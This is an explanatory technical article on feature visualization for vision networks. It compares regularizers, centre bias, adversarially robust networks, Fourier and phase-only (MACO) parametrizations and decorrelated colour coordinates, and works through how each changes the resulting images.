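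Baust and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian with a Sobolev filter, which weakens high frequencies less steeply, and got sharper images. In a separate experiment, they reconstructed 1,000 photographs from one network's internal activations and had a second network classify the reconstructions. For reconstructions from VGG19, the second network classified 44.0% correctly when they used total variation, 43.5% when they smoothed the gradient, and 13.8% when they smoothed both the gradient and the image. For DenseNet121, the figures were 5.9%, 4.5% and 10.4%, so the worst method for one network was the best for the other. Reconstructing an image is a different objective from maximizing an activation, but the reversal gives reason to doubt that one smoothing method suits every network.

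A bilateral filter tries to blur without crossing edges. It replaces each pixel $x_i$ by a weighted average of its neighbours $x_j$, with weights

$$w_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|i-j\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2} - \frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right),$$

so a neighbour counts for little if it is far away or has a very different colour. The price is the extra setting $\sigma_c$, which decides how large a difference counts as an edge.

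In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) made a rare check of feature visualizations against a known pattern. They pasted artificial square lesions into MRI slices and trained a small network to detect them. The network was 99% accurate, and the images for its deeper channels filled with near-square rectangles. A variant of the bilateral filter smoothed these images too drastically, while total variation had a subtler effect. Rotating and shifting the image left artifacts along its borders. Another of their networks classified scans by sex with 92% accuracy, but they had no known pattern to look for in its images, and those from the deeper layers remained hard to interpret.

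### Centre bias and average images

Smoothing does not stop an image from filling with repeated parts. A gradient step on "ostrich" strengthens the ostriches already in the image and also starts new ones, and a program cannot easily separate the two changes. Centre bias, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, works by controlling where and when the program draws:

1. Smooth heavily at first, which tends to produce one blurry object in the middle.
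2. Enlarge the canvas in stages, from 227 to 327 pixels across, while reducing the smoothing and the step size. Optimize only patches whose centres lie near the middle.
3. Sharpen the central region alone for 30 steps.
4. Finish with 10 steps that may fall anywhere on the canvas.

The result has far fewer duplicates. It also has one central object, like a typical ImageNet photograph, but the procedure favours that layout, so the object's position is not evidence about the unit.

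In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues also started the optimization from averages of real photographs. For each class, they grouped about 1,300 training images into ten clusters according to the network's internal activations. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and ran the optimizer from that blurry average. For the "bell pepper" class, this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers.

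The starting image can determine much of the final picture. Centre bias alone produced a milk can without a relevant setting, while starting from an average image with a blurry brown surface produced a milk can on a table. The colours and layout came from photographs, and the optimizer filled in the details. In other cases the starting image had little influence. Optimizing the "bell pepper" output turned stuffed peppers into whole ones, and optimizing the "ostrich" output produced ostriches even from an average composed mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. One hidden unit gave something like a turtle with goggles from every starting image tried. Content that appears from such different starting images is better evidence about a unit than content that appears from only one.

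### Seven methods side by side

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows images from seven methods for the same ImageNet classes. Six of the methods optimize pixels directly, including the patch prior, which makes small patches of the image more like patches from real photographs. The seventh searches the inputs of a trained image generator. The table combines the survey's observations with those in the 2016 paper, which contains an earlier version of the comparison.

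| Method | Main effect on the picture | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | Fewer extreme pixel values | Unnatural colours; repeated parts, such as ostrich heads without bodies |
| Gaussian blur | Less high-frequency noise | Soft edges, unnatural colours, repeated parts |
| Patch prior | More realistic local colours | Repeated parts, missing detail |
| Total variation | Less noise, with sharper edges | Unnatural colours, repeated parts |
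| Centre bias | Usually one central object | Unnatural colours, little setting |
| Average-image start | Natural colours and a plausible setting | Some repeated parts |
| Image generator | The most natural colours and overall structure | Little variety |

The survey calls the comparison subjective. Its three authors helped develop four of the seven methods, including the three at the bottom of the table. They used classes for which earlier papers had published images, rather than picking classes to suit their own methods.

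Repeated parts in a visualization could mean that the network learned the shiny green skin of a pepper but not the shape of a whole one. The survey also suggests that they could come from optimizing pixels, since adding another patch of skin is easier than coordinating changes across the whole image. Unrecognizable images from early work led some researchers to conclude that classifiers ignore an object's overall structure and learn only a few distinctive colours and textures. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues obtained beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels and argued that earlier regularizers had been too weak. Their argument is convincing for these images because decay and blurring contain no information about where a beetle's legs go. The argument would be weaker if the optimization had started from averaged photographs of beetles.

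### Choosing settings by eye

Yosinski and colleagues combined four regularizers: L2 decay, Gaussian blur, and two rules that set pixels to zero. One rule zeroes pixels with small values, and the other zeroes pixels that contribute little to the activation $a$. They estimated each pixel's contribution as $\left|\sum_c x_c \,\partial a/\partial x_c\right|$, where $x_c$ is the pixel's value in colour channel $c$. They ran 300 random combinations of settings, reviewed the images, and kept four that "complement each other well."

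The four styles differ greatly for the same "gorilla" output, from high-frequency to low-frequency patterns and from dense images to sparse outlines. One combination removed 90% of the pixels after each step, and another removed none. Someone who saw only one style might mistake its texture or sparseness for a property of the gorilla unit. Yosinski and colleagues recommend looking at all four together, but they made all their hidden-layer images with just one, which used very light decay and a one-pixel blur every four steps.

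For output classes, choosing by appearance is partly justified because the label gives something to check the picture against. No combination of decay and blur could draw a gorilla unless the network contained information about gorillas. Hidden units have no labels, so an accurate picture of a texture that people have no name for may look like a failed one, and a search for recognizable images would reject the settings that produced it. The four good combinations out of 300 show that the method can produce recognizable images, but not how many of the other 296 gave something different. For most classes, the team also selected the published pictures for being interpretable.

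### Adversarially trained networks

The noise could be an artifact that a good method removes, or it could be a correct result. Flovik treats it as an artifact, describing his penalties as keeping the image coherent and not "adversarial or noisy". But ordinary networks do respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, and pixel ascent finds them. If the noise consists of such patterns, a regularizer hides part of what the network does. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) warn in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that regularization may suppress useful features of the representation.

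Adversarial training makes it possible to test these views, because it changes the network and leaves the visualization method alone. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss $L$, a measure of classification error, on training images. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

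Here $\theta$ again denotes the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label, and $\delta$ is a small change to the image. For small $\varepsilon$, the inner maximum is roughly $L_\theta(x,y) + \varepsilon\|\nabla_x L_\theta\|$. Training therefore penalizes large gradient norms, which discourages the many tiny slopes that made the earlier static so effective.

Engstrom and colleagues trained ordinary and robust ResNet-50 classifiers, then maximized individual units in the layer before the output. They used gradient ascent with no regularizer, starting from noise or from photographs. For the ordinary network, the resulting images usually looked meaningless or much like the starting image. For the robust network, recognizable features appeared, and each unit produced the same concept from different starting images. The test photographs that activated a unit most strongly also contained that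 concept, so the concept was not merely a product of the optimization.

They also altered one photograph to try to make its activations in that layer match another's. Tiny changes were enough with the ordinary network, but a close match with the robust network required changes much larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training, and the altered photograph came to resemble the second one.

Optimizing class outputs gives similar results. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, raised class scores on a robust ResNet-50 and got varied, realistic pictures of ImageNet classes. This is weaker evidence about noise, because they started from random images with the same average colours and pixel correlations as photographs of the class, and limited how far the optimizer could change them. The starting image therefore supplied some of the colour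 and layout, as with the average-image method. The network was also only 45% accurate. Its pictures scored higher than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on a measure that rewards confident classifications by another network (259 against 233). Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks too. The pictures did much worse than BigGAN's on a measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better (36.0 against 7.4).

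These experiments are evidence that architecture alone doesn't explain the noise. Engstrom and colleagues' two networks have the same strides and pooling, yet plain pixel ascent gives recognizable features in only one of them, so the learned weights must matter a great deal. Uneven overlap can still add a checkerboard pattern, and jitter is a reasonable remedy for that part of the noise.

The clear pictures come from a robust network, which has different weights and may rely on different features, so they aren't the ordinary network's pictures with the noise removed. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on what a network learns, so the preference for human-like features now comes from the training instead of the visualization method. As a compromise, *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier trained against smaller perturbations, which keeps high accuracy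 and still supports image synthesis.

Both accounts of the noise are therefore partly right, and removing it can hide a difference between networks. A heavily regularized picture from an ordinary network can look much like an unregularized picture from a robust one, even though an input change too small to see can change the ordinary network's answer far more easily.

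## Fourier parametrizations: scaled frequencies and fixed amplitudes

A Fourier parametrization stores an image as a sum of waves. A program can then scale the waves by frequency so that broad patterns grow faster than fine ones, or fix the amplitude of every wave and adjust only its phase, or position. Neither method changes the network or adds a penalty to the objective.

### Waves in photographs

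For a grey image with $N$ pixels on each side, the two-dimensional Fourier transform gives one complex number $F(u,v)$ per wave. The inverse transform adds up the waves to recover the image:

$$x(m,n) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v} F(u,v)\, e^{2\pi i (um+vn)/N}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ give the position of a pixel, and the wave completes $u$ cycles across the image and $v$ cycles down it. The number $k = \sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ sets how fine the wave's stripes are, and the ratio of $u$ to $v$ sets their direction. Dividing $k$ by $N$ gives the frequency $f$ in cycles per pixel. Vertical stripes one pixel wide have $f = 0.5$, the highest frequency possible along a row.

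The absolute value of $F(u,v)$ is the wave's amplitude, which sets the contrast of its stripes, and the angle is its phase, which sets where the light and dark bands fall. Moving an image sideways changes only the phases if the pixels that leave one edge reappear at the other. The coefficient $F(0,0)$ is the sum of all pixels, so it sets the average brightness. Because pixel values are real numbers, the coefficients for $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ have equal amplitudes and opposite phases, so a program needs to store only about half of the coefficients.

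In photographs, amplitude is roughly proportional to $1/f$. The Fourier transform does not force this pattern, since static, an image of independent random pixels, has about the same amplitude at every frequency. When amplitude follows $1/f$, doubling the frequency cuts a wave's energy, the square of its amplitude, to a quarter. But there are about four times as many waves between $2f$ and $4f$ as between $f$ and $2f$, so each such band has about the same total energy. Enlarging part of a photograph therefore leaves the overall shape of its spectrum much the same.

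### Why Fourier coordinates remove correlations

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. *Feature Visualization* recommends optimizing in whitened coordinates, where the data are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every coordinate. The data are uncorrelated in Fourier coordinates whenever the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position.

Shifting every photograph one pixel to the right multiplies $F(u,v)$ by $e^{-2\pi i u/N}$. The correlation between two waves is the average, over many photographs, of $F(u,v)$ times the complex conjugate of $F(u',v')$, so the shift multiplies this average by $e^{-2\pi i (u-u')/N}$. If the statistics are the same everywhere, the shift cannot change the average. When $u$ and $u'$ differ, the multiplier is not 1, so the average must be zero. A vertical shift gives the same result when $v$ and $v'$ differ,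 so different waves are uncorrelated.

The sum and difference coordinates in the earlier two-pixel example are the Fourier transform of a two-pixel image. If each pixel has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, the sum coordinate has a variance of 1.9, the difference coordinate has a variance of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation completes the whitening. Dividing each Fourier coefficient by its typical amplitude whitens a full-sized image in the same way.

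Photographs satisfy the assumption only approximately. Skies tend to be at the top, photographers centre their subjects, and opposite edges of a picture do not join up. Olah and colleagues also describe the coefficients as independent, but the argument shows only that they are uncorrelated. At the edge of an object, waves of many frequencies line up, and their phases depend on one another in ways that pairwise correlations do not detect. Replacing a photograph's phases with random ones while keeping the amplitudes preserves the pairwise statistics, but the objects disappear and the image looks something like clouds.

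Olah and colleagues call whitening "a good first guess" for a preconditioner. It is a guess because whitening evens out the variance of photographs across frequencies, while how easily gradient ascent climbs depends on the curvature of the objective. Whitening would match the curvature if networks were more sensitive to frequencies that are weaker in photographs. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested that later layers put larger weights on high-frequency filters, which would be some evidence for this. The method began when Mordvintsev found that normalizing the frequencies of the gradient had a large effect on the images. Olah then reinterpreted this as gradient ascent in a different basis.

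### The scaled Fourier algorithm

The usual algorithm optimizes an array $z$ of complex coefficients and computes the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $w$ is a fixed array of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapts the weighting code from the *Lucid* library. For an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the rule is

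$$w(f) = \frac{\sqrt{WH}}{\max\!\big(f,\; 1/\max(W,H)\big)^{d}}, \qquad d = 1.$$

The inner maximum prevents division by zero. It gives the average brightness, where $f = 0$, the same weight as a wave with one cycle across the longer side. The exponent $d$, which the code calls the decay power, sets how steeply the weights fall with frequency. The documentation of Lucent, a version of *Lucid* for the PyTorch framework, also lists a default of 1 for $d$.

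With the settings that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, a full run goes as follows:

1. Draw the real and imaginary parts of every coefficient in $z$ at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. Both ryanholbrook and Lucent use a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. Multiply each coefficient by its weight $w(f)$.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform. The ryanholbrook code then divides the result by 4.
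4. Convert the colour axes to red, green and blue, and pass each value through a sigmoid so that it lies between 0 and 1.
5. Pad the image by 16 pixels, apply the random shifts, scaling and rotation listed in the first section, and crop off the padding.
6. Run the network and pass the gradient of the activation back through all these operations to $z$.
7. Update $z$ with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, and return to step 2 until 2,560 steps are complete.

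With these settings, the pixel values in a 128-pixel-square starting image typically differ from mid-grey by only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adam's first step then moves the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient by 0.05, five times the standard deviation of their starting values. Little of the starting image's pattern remains visible, but the image can still affect the result because it determines the signs of those first moves.

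### What the weights speed up and slow down

For a square image, the weight simplifies to $N^2/k$. The inverse transform divides by $N^2$, so a coefficient of a given size produces a wave with contrast proportional to $1/k$, whatever the size of the image. Adam's first step changes every coefficient by the same amount, so it changes a wave with one cycle across the image 60 times as much as a wave with 60 cycles. Plain gradient ascent applies the weight twice, as in the two-pixel example, so the ratio is 3,600.

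The weights still allow fine detail. Suppose the gradient for the real part of one coefficient always has the same sign, so that Adam adds 0.05 to that part at every step. The table shows the range of pixel values that would result if the image contained only that coefficient's wave. It uses the ryanholbrook rule for a 128-pixel image and leaves out the colour conversion.

| Cycles across the image | Weight | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 2,560 steps |
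|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| 60 | 273 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.26 to 0.74 |

After 100 steps, the broadest wave has nearly full contrast, while the finest is almost invisible. After 2,560 steps, the finest wave has strong contrast too. The default in ryanholbrook's code is 500 steps, which would leave the finest wave faint. Two people who visualize the same unit with the same parametrization but different numbers of steps could therefore disagree about whether the unit responds to fine texture.

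The random shifts hold back some of the fine waves. Moving the image by one pixel swaps the light and dark bands of one-pixel stripes but moves a wave 128 pixels long by less than 3 degrees of its cycle. The shifts act mainly against detail that depends on exact alignment, so a fine texture that the unit detects at any position can still form. The weights slow the formation of all fine detail.

The one-pixel gradient blur in the previous section affects waves 20 and 128 pixels long almost equally, whereas the $1/f$ weights favour the longer wave by about 6 to 1 under Adam. Images therefore tend to develop large areas of light and colour first, then finer detail that fits into that layout.

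Without the weights, this preference disappears. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, visualized three convolutional networks and a vision transformer by optimizing Fourier coefficients for 1,000 steps. They write the image as $\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$, with no weights, and update $z$ by plain gradient ascent. An unweighted Fourier transform only rotates the axes and rescales all lengths equally, so plain ascent moves the image in the same direction as it would on pixels. This conflicts with their argument that the form inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts. If their images are smoother than pixel-optimized ones, something else must be the cause, perhaps the random transformations they also apply or weights that their software includes but their equations omit.

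### High frequencies in a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tested whether scaled Fourier coefficients give natural spectra on a ViT. They made ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by maximizing the ViT's logit for that class, then compared the average amplitude spectrum of these 10,000 images with that of the ImageNet training photographs. The visualizations had much more energy at high frequencies.

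Fel and colleagues did not see this effect in LeNet, an early network for recognizing digits, or in VGG, a convolutional classifier from 2014. They suggest that the weights stop working when a network is too deep, and high frequencies "eventually come through". This fits the arithmetic above, since the weights only delay high frequencies and a persistent gradient can overcome the delay. They also report that deeper models need more and stronger transformations, and that for modern architectures no number of them is enough.

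Depth may not be the whole explanation, because a ViT differs from VGG in many other ways. The division into patches may also contribute. Each patch passes through the same weights, so the gradient can repeat the same fine pattern in every patch even though the patches do not overlap. Zhu and Cangelosi found similar patterns when they made small changes to photographs to fool two networks. The changes for ViT-B/16, a standard transformer with 16-pixel patches, formed a grid or checkerboard, while those for a convolutional ResNet had less structure or none. They suggest that the patches may be responsible. But their experiment altered photographs directly and penalized total variation, so it shows that the transformer's gradient contains such patterns, not that the patterns account for the excess that Fel and colleagues measured.

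Zhu and Cangelosi also found the transformer's class images more abstract and diffuse than those of the convolutional networks, with no clear outlines. They conclude that optimization gets harder as models grow, especially for large transformers. But the transformer was also the largest of their four networks, with 86 million parameters against 4 to 26 million for the others, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and architecture.

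### Fixing the amplitudes

Fel and colleagues' remedy is magnitude-constrained optimization, or MACO. It writes each coefficient as $r e^{i\varphi}$, with amplitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$, and changes only the phase:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

As before, $a$ is the activation and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The amplitudes $r$ are averages over a set of photographs $\mathcal{D}$, such as ImageNet, and need to be computed only once. Fixing the amplitudes halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need to choose a decay power or a penalty weight.

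The scaled method lets high-frequency energy build up over a long run, whereas MACO keeps the energy at each frequency constant throughout. An image's total energy is the sum of the energies of its waves, so MACO also fixes the overall contrast. The formulation by Erhan and colleagues similarly held the magnitude of the whole image constant, but it did not fix each frequency separately.

MACO also favors broad patterns, so it acts as a preconditioner as well as a constraint. Shifting a wave's phase by a small angle changes the image in proportion to the wave's amplitude. Because average amplitudes fall roughly as $1/f$, equal phase shifts at all frequencies change broad patterns more than fine ones. The weights in the scaled method have a similar effect.

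The justification for optimizing phase comes from research on human vision. People shown an image that combines the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another usually recognize the photograph that supplied the phases. Fel and colleagues cite five works to support the claim that phase drives object recognition. But the title of one of these, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), calls rapid scene categorization "an amplitude-based process". Amplitudes may thus carry useful information about the type of scene, such as the strong horizontal structure of a coastline, and MACO gives every unit the same amplitudes. Networks also may not recognize objects using the same information as people.

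MACO needs only two transformations. Each step adds uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the pixels, then takes a random crop and resizes it for the network. The crop size comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 25% of the image and a standard deviation of 10%. Fel and colleagues run 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0. Since the parameters are angles, a step of that size turns a phase by about 57 degrees. Steps this large would quickly saturate ordinary pixel values, but a phase returns to its starting point after a full turn.

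The network receives only a crop of the canvas at a time. A crop a quarter as wide as the canvas contains only a quarter of each wave's cycles, so after resizing, fine detail reaches the network at a coarser scale. The $1/f$ pattern is about the same at every scale, so a typical crop keeps a roughly natural spectrum, although the constraint applies exactly only to the full canvas.

Some default settings in the software differ from those in the paper. Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the documentation for a library that implements the method, lists the same optimizer and number of steps, but the library's defaults are 32 crops per step, noise of 0.08, and an average crop size that shrinks steadily from 50% to 5% of the image. If the percentage refers to width, the average crop on the default 512 by 512 pixel canvas shrinks from 256 pixels across to about 26. Early steps then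 shape the broad layout, and late steps optimize small regions separately. The defaults may therefore produce a different balance between whole objects and repeated parts than the published images show.

MACO also produces a transparency mask. It averages the pixel gradients it already computes during optimization to estimate which regions changed most, and the mask fades out the rest. This affects which parts of the picture a viewer notices but doesn't change the optimized image.

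### What each part of MACO contributes

Fel and colleagues tested the parts of MACO on FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. They removed the mask, then the crops, then the noise, so each MACO row in the table also lacks the parts removed in the rows above it. The plausibility score measures how far a visualization's internal activations in the network are from those of photographs of its class. FID compares the visualizations as a group with photographs, using another network's activations. Lower scores on both measures mean more realistic visualizations.

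| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| … and without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| … and without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Scaled Fourier with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Scaled Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the logit and made the images less realistic on both measures. Fel and colleagues conclude that images close to natural ones do not necessarily maximize the logit. Jitter produced the same conflict between activation and readability in GoogLeNet.

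Without transformations, the phase-only version reached a logit of 11.7, compared with 12.4 for the scaled Fourier version, which could also change the amplitudes. Fixing the amplitudes lowered the logit by only about 6%. The phase-only images scored slightly better on plausibility but slightly worse on FID. A natural spectrum alone evidently does little to make the images realistic, because the optimizer can still find many unrealistic images that excite the network.

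The complete MACO outperforms the scaled method with transformations on both measures of realism, in Fel and colleagues' wider benchmark, and in their study with human participants. But the two methods use different transformations, and the ablation doesn't include scaled Fourier coefficients with MACO's crops and noise, so we can't tell from it how much of the advantage comes from the fixed amplitudes. The crops clearly have a large effect, since removing them raised FID by 91 points, more than the 48-point gap between the two complete methods.

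The results also count against the claim that fixing the amplitudes keeps visualizations in the space of natural images. Fel and colleagues describe the constraint this way in their abstract, and Yamauchi and colleagues describe MACO similarly. In their main text, Fel and colleagues more carefully call each image "naturally plausible in the frequency domain". Natural amplitudes combined with random phases produce cloud-like images that have the right spectrum but contain no objects. Individual photographs also differ from the average spectrum, sometimes greatly, so a real photograph would almost never satisfy the constraint exactly.

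### The choice of unit still matters

In 2025, Yamauchi and colleagues used MACO as one step in a system that explains a classifier's decisions in words. For each photograph, they identified the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted class and used MACO to make an image that maximized the sum of their activations. They then checked whether the classifier gave this image the same label as the photograph.

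Across 1,000 photographs, the labels matched 92% of the time for a ResNet-50 but only 11% for a ViT. When Yamauchi and colleagues replaced the ViT's neurons with sparse autoencoder features, the match rate rose to 99%. The same change raised the rate from 8% to 89% for a second transformer, trained without labels by a method called DINO, but lowered it from 92% to 83% for the ResNet-50. They attribute the difference to transformers mixing several concepts in each neuron, which sparse autoencoders help to separate.

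The parametrization was the same before and after the change, so fixing the amplitudes was not enough to get useful images from the transformers. Some of the reported difficulty in visualizing them may come from the choice of unit and not from high-frequency noise. However, a matching label does not show that a person could read the image, since adversarial static can also produce the right label. It also does not show that the classifier processed the image the same way as the photograph. For the ViT with the autoencoder, the cosine similarity between the two sets of class scores was only 0.44, where 1 would mean they were proportional.

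### A grating that fixed amplitudes cannot show

A simple example shows what the amplitude constraint can hide. Suppose a unit multiplies each pixel of a 128-pixel-wide image by the matching value of a grating, a pattern of regular parallel stripes that fills the image, with 16 cycles across it, and adds up the results. Among all images with the same average brightness and total contrast, the grating itself activates this unit most, and all its energy is in a single wave.

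The scaled Fourier method finds this image easily because, near mid-grey, almost all of the gradient falls on the coefficient for that wave. The weights mainly affect how quickly the stripes appear. After 500 steps, the stripes are clear and the rest of the image is still nearly blank.

MACO cannot produce a pure grating. If the fixed amplitudes follow the $1/f$ rule exactly, the wave with 16 cycles holds about 0.03% of the image's energy, excluding average brightness. The optimizer can adjust this wave's phase to match the unit's preferred position, but it cannot make the wave stronger. The activation therefore reaches about 1.6% of what a pure grating with the same total contrast would give. The phases of the other waves have no effect on the unit, so they keep their starting values. The result looks like random clouds, with stripes too faint to notice. A viewer would learn nothing about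 the unit from this picture and might mistake the unit for a detector of cloudy textures.

A small patch of stripes is easier to show than a full grating, because cutting a grating down to a few cycles spreads its energy over a band of neighbouring frequencies. Across all directions, waves within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of 16 cycles hold about 15% of the energy, and the optimizer can align the phases of those that run in roughly the right direction so that they reinforce one another in one place. MACO can therefore depict edges, eyes and other local shapes, which involve many frequencies. It does worse on patterns that are more regular and cover more of the canvas, because they contain fewer waves.

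Random noise and crops would complicate the calculation, and few real units are as simple as this one. But units that respond strongly to regular patterns seem to be common. Using a method that did not fix the amplitudes, Zhu and Cangelosi found wave-like stripes in the early layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and honeycombs, grids and checkerboards in the middle ones. In the first two layers of the transformer, they found repeated dots, lines and directional stripes resembling fabric. Some of the repetition may come from their objective, since repeating a feature across the image increases the activation of a whole channel. But MACO would tend to weaken such patterns even where the network responds to them.

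The same limit matters when someone uses visualizations to look for faults in a classifier, such as reliance on a spurious feature, which happens to accompany a class in the training data without being part of it. The feature could be a regular watermark or a fine pattern left by a camera, with its energy at a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues warn that a visualization may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal spurious features. Such a visualization would probably score worse on their measures of realism, so choosing a method by those scores could favour one that hides the fault.

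## Decorrelated colour

The Fourier transform removes correlations between different positions in an image, but it leaves the red, green and blue values at each position as correlated as before. Programs that follow the recipe in *Feature Visualization* therefore make a second change of coordinates, mixing the three colour channels with a 3 by 3 matrix.

### Why red, green and blue rise together

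Wronski (2020) explains in *Dimensionality reduction for image and texture set compression* that light modulates every colour channel of the surface it falls on. Suppose a brown surface reflects 60% of red light, 40% of green and 20% of blue. Under full white light its pixel values are (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), and in deep shade they might be (0.15, 0.1, 0.05). All three fall by the same factor, so a pixel with a high red value probably has high green and blue values too.

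ChainerCV, a library for training vision networks, contains measurements of this effect in ImageNet. It stores the principal axes of the colours, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the colours vary along them:

| Axis | Direction in (red, green, blue) | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | (0.57, 0.58, 0.58) | 0.2175 | 90% |
| Orange to blue | (0.72, 0.00, −0.69) | 0.0188 | 8% |
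| Magenta to green | (0.40, −0.81, 0.42) | 0.0045 | 2% |

Multiplying these back together gives the covariance matrix of the three channels:

$$C \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.080 & 0.070 & 0.063 \\ 0.070 & 0.076 & 0.072 \\ 0.063 & 0.072 & 0.084 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correlation is about 0.90 between red and green, 0.90 between green and blue, and 0.77 between red and blue. Despite these correlations, a gradient step in RGB can raise green while lowering red and blue as easily as it can raise all three, which is far more common in photographs.

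### The matrix and its square roots

The procedure has four steps:

1. Treat every pixel in the training images as a list of three numbers, subtract the average colour of the whole collection, and compute the covariance matrix $C$. (Subtracting each image's own average would leave out the differences between bright and dark pictures.)
2. Find a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = C$, which is a kind of square root.
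3. Let the optimizer adjust three decorrelated channels. At each pixel, multiply their values by $A$ to get red, green and blue.
4. Squash the results into the valid range.

Many matrices satisfy step 2. Cholesky decomposition gives a triangular one. Another method multiplies each principal axis by its standard deviation and uses the results as columns. With the ImageNet figures above, that gives

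$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.265 & 0.099 & 0.027 \\ 0.271 & -0.001 & -0.055 \\ 0.272 & -0.095 & 0.028 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A third choice, the symmetric root, rotates the coordinates so that each decorrelated channel stays as close as possible to one of the original colours.

*Feature Visualization* says that its colour step uses Cholesky decomposition, but the published code uses a different method. Participants in the online discussion *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset* (Chebykin and others, 2020) point out that the matrix stored in Lucid is not triangular, as a Cholesky factor would be, and that its name refers to singular value decomposition, a way of finding the principal axes. Chebykin multiplied the stored matrix by itself and recovered the covariance he had measured, up to a constant factor. ProGamerGov's answer explains how to compute the matrix from the principal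 axes. The code also divides the matrix by the length of its longest column, which puzzled the participants. This rescales all three channels equally, so it changes the size of the steps but not their hue.

Some tutorials leave out the scaling. *Feature visualisation* (2018), a coding walk-through with almost the same title as the original article, maps decorrelated colours to RGB using only the principal directions. These directions have length one, so the matrix only rotates the colour axes, and this rotation leaves plain gradient ascent unchanged.

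### One gradient, several hues

If the activation has a gradient of (0.2, 1.0, −0.8) with respect to the red, green and blue values of a mid-grey pixel, a step along this gradient turns the pixel yellow-green. Its hue is 87° on a colour wheel with red at 0°, yellow at 60° and green at 120°.

Plain ascent in decorrelated coordinates multiplies the gradient by $AA^\top$, which is $C$:

$$C \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 1.0 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.036 \\ 0.033 \\ 0.018 \end{pmatrix}$$

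All three channels now rise, and the hue is 50°, a slightly orange yellow. If both steps are 0.26 long in RGB, the ordinary step takes the pixel from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.54, 0.70, 0.34), a distinct green, while the decorrelated step takes it to about (0.68, 0.66, 0.59), a pale beige.

Along the principal axes, the original gradient has a component of 0.23 towards brightness, 0.70 towards orange and 1.07 towards green. The matrix multiplies these by the variances in the table above, which gives 0.049, 0.013 and 0.005, so green goes from the largest component to the smallest.

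Every square root of $C$ gives this same step under plain ascent. In the discussion of Lucid's code, Chebykin describes using the symmetric root and suggests that the difference from the principal-axis version is probably irrelevant. That is right for plain ascent but not for Adam, whose steps depend on the axes. The table gives the hue of Adam's first step for the gradient above and for the gradient (1, 1, 1) of a unit that responds only to brightness.

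| Colour coordinates | Yellow-green gradient | Brightness-only gradient |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 60°, yellow | grey |
| Principal axes | 56°, yellow | 3°, red |
| Symmetric root | 45°, yellow-orange | nearly grey |
| Cholesky, red first | 99°, yellowish green | 214°, blue |

The red and blue tints come from how Adam scales its steps, not from the unit. ImageNet's brightness axis is not exactly grey, so a grey gradient also has a component along the orange axis, about 300 times smaller than the one along brightness. Adam's scaling removes this difference in size, so it takes a full step along both axes.

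Cholesky coordinates also depend on the order of the variables, as the R Documentation's *whiten* page notes. Listing blue first instead of red changes the hue of the first step for the yellow-green gradient from 99° to 26°, which is orange.

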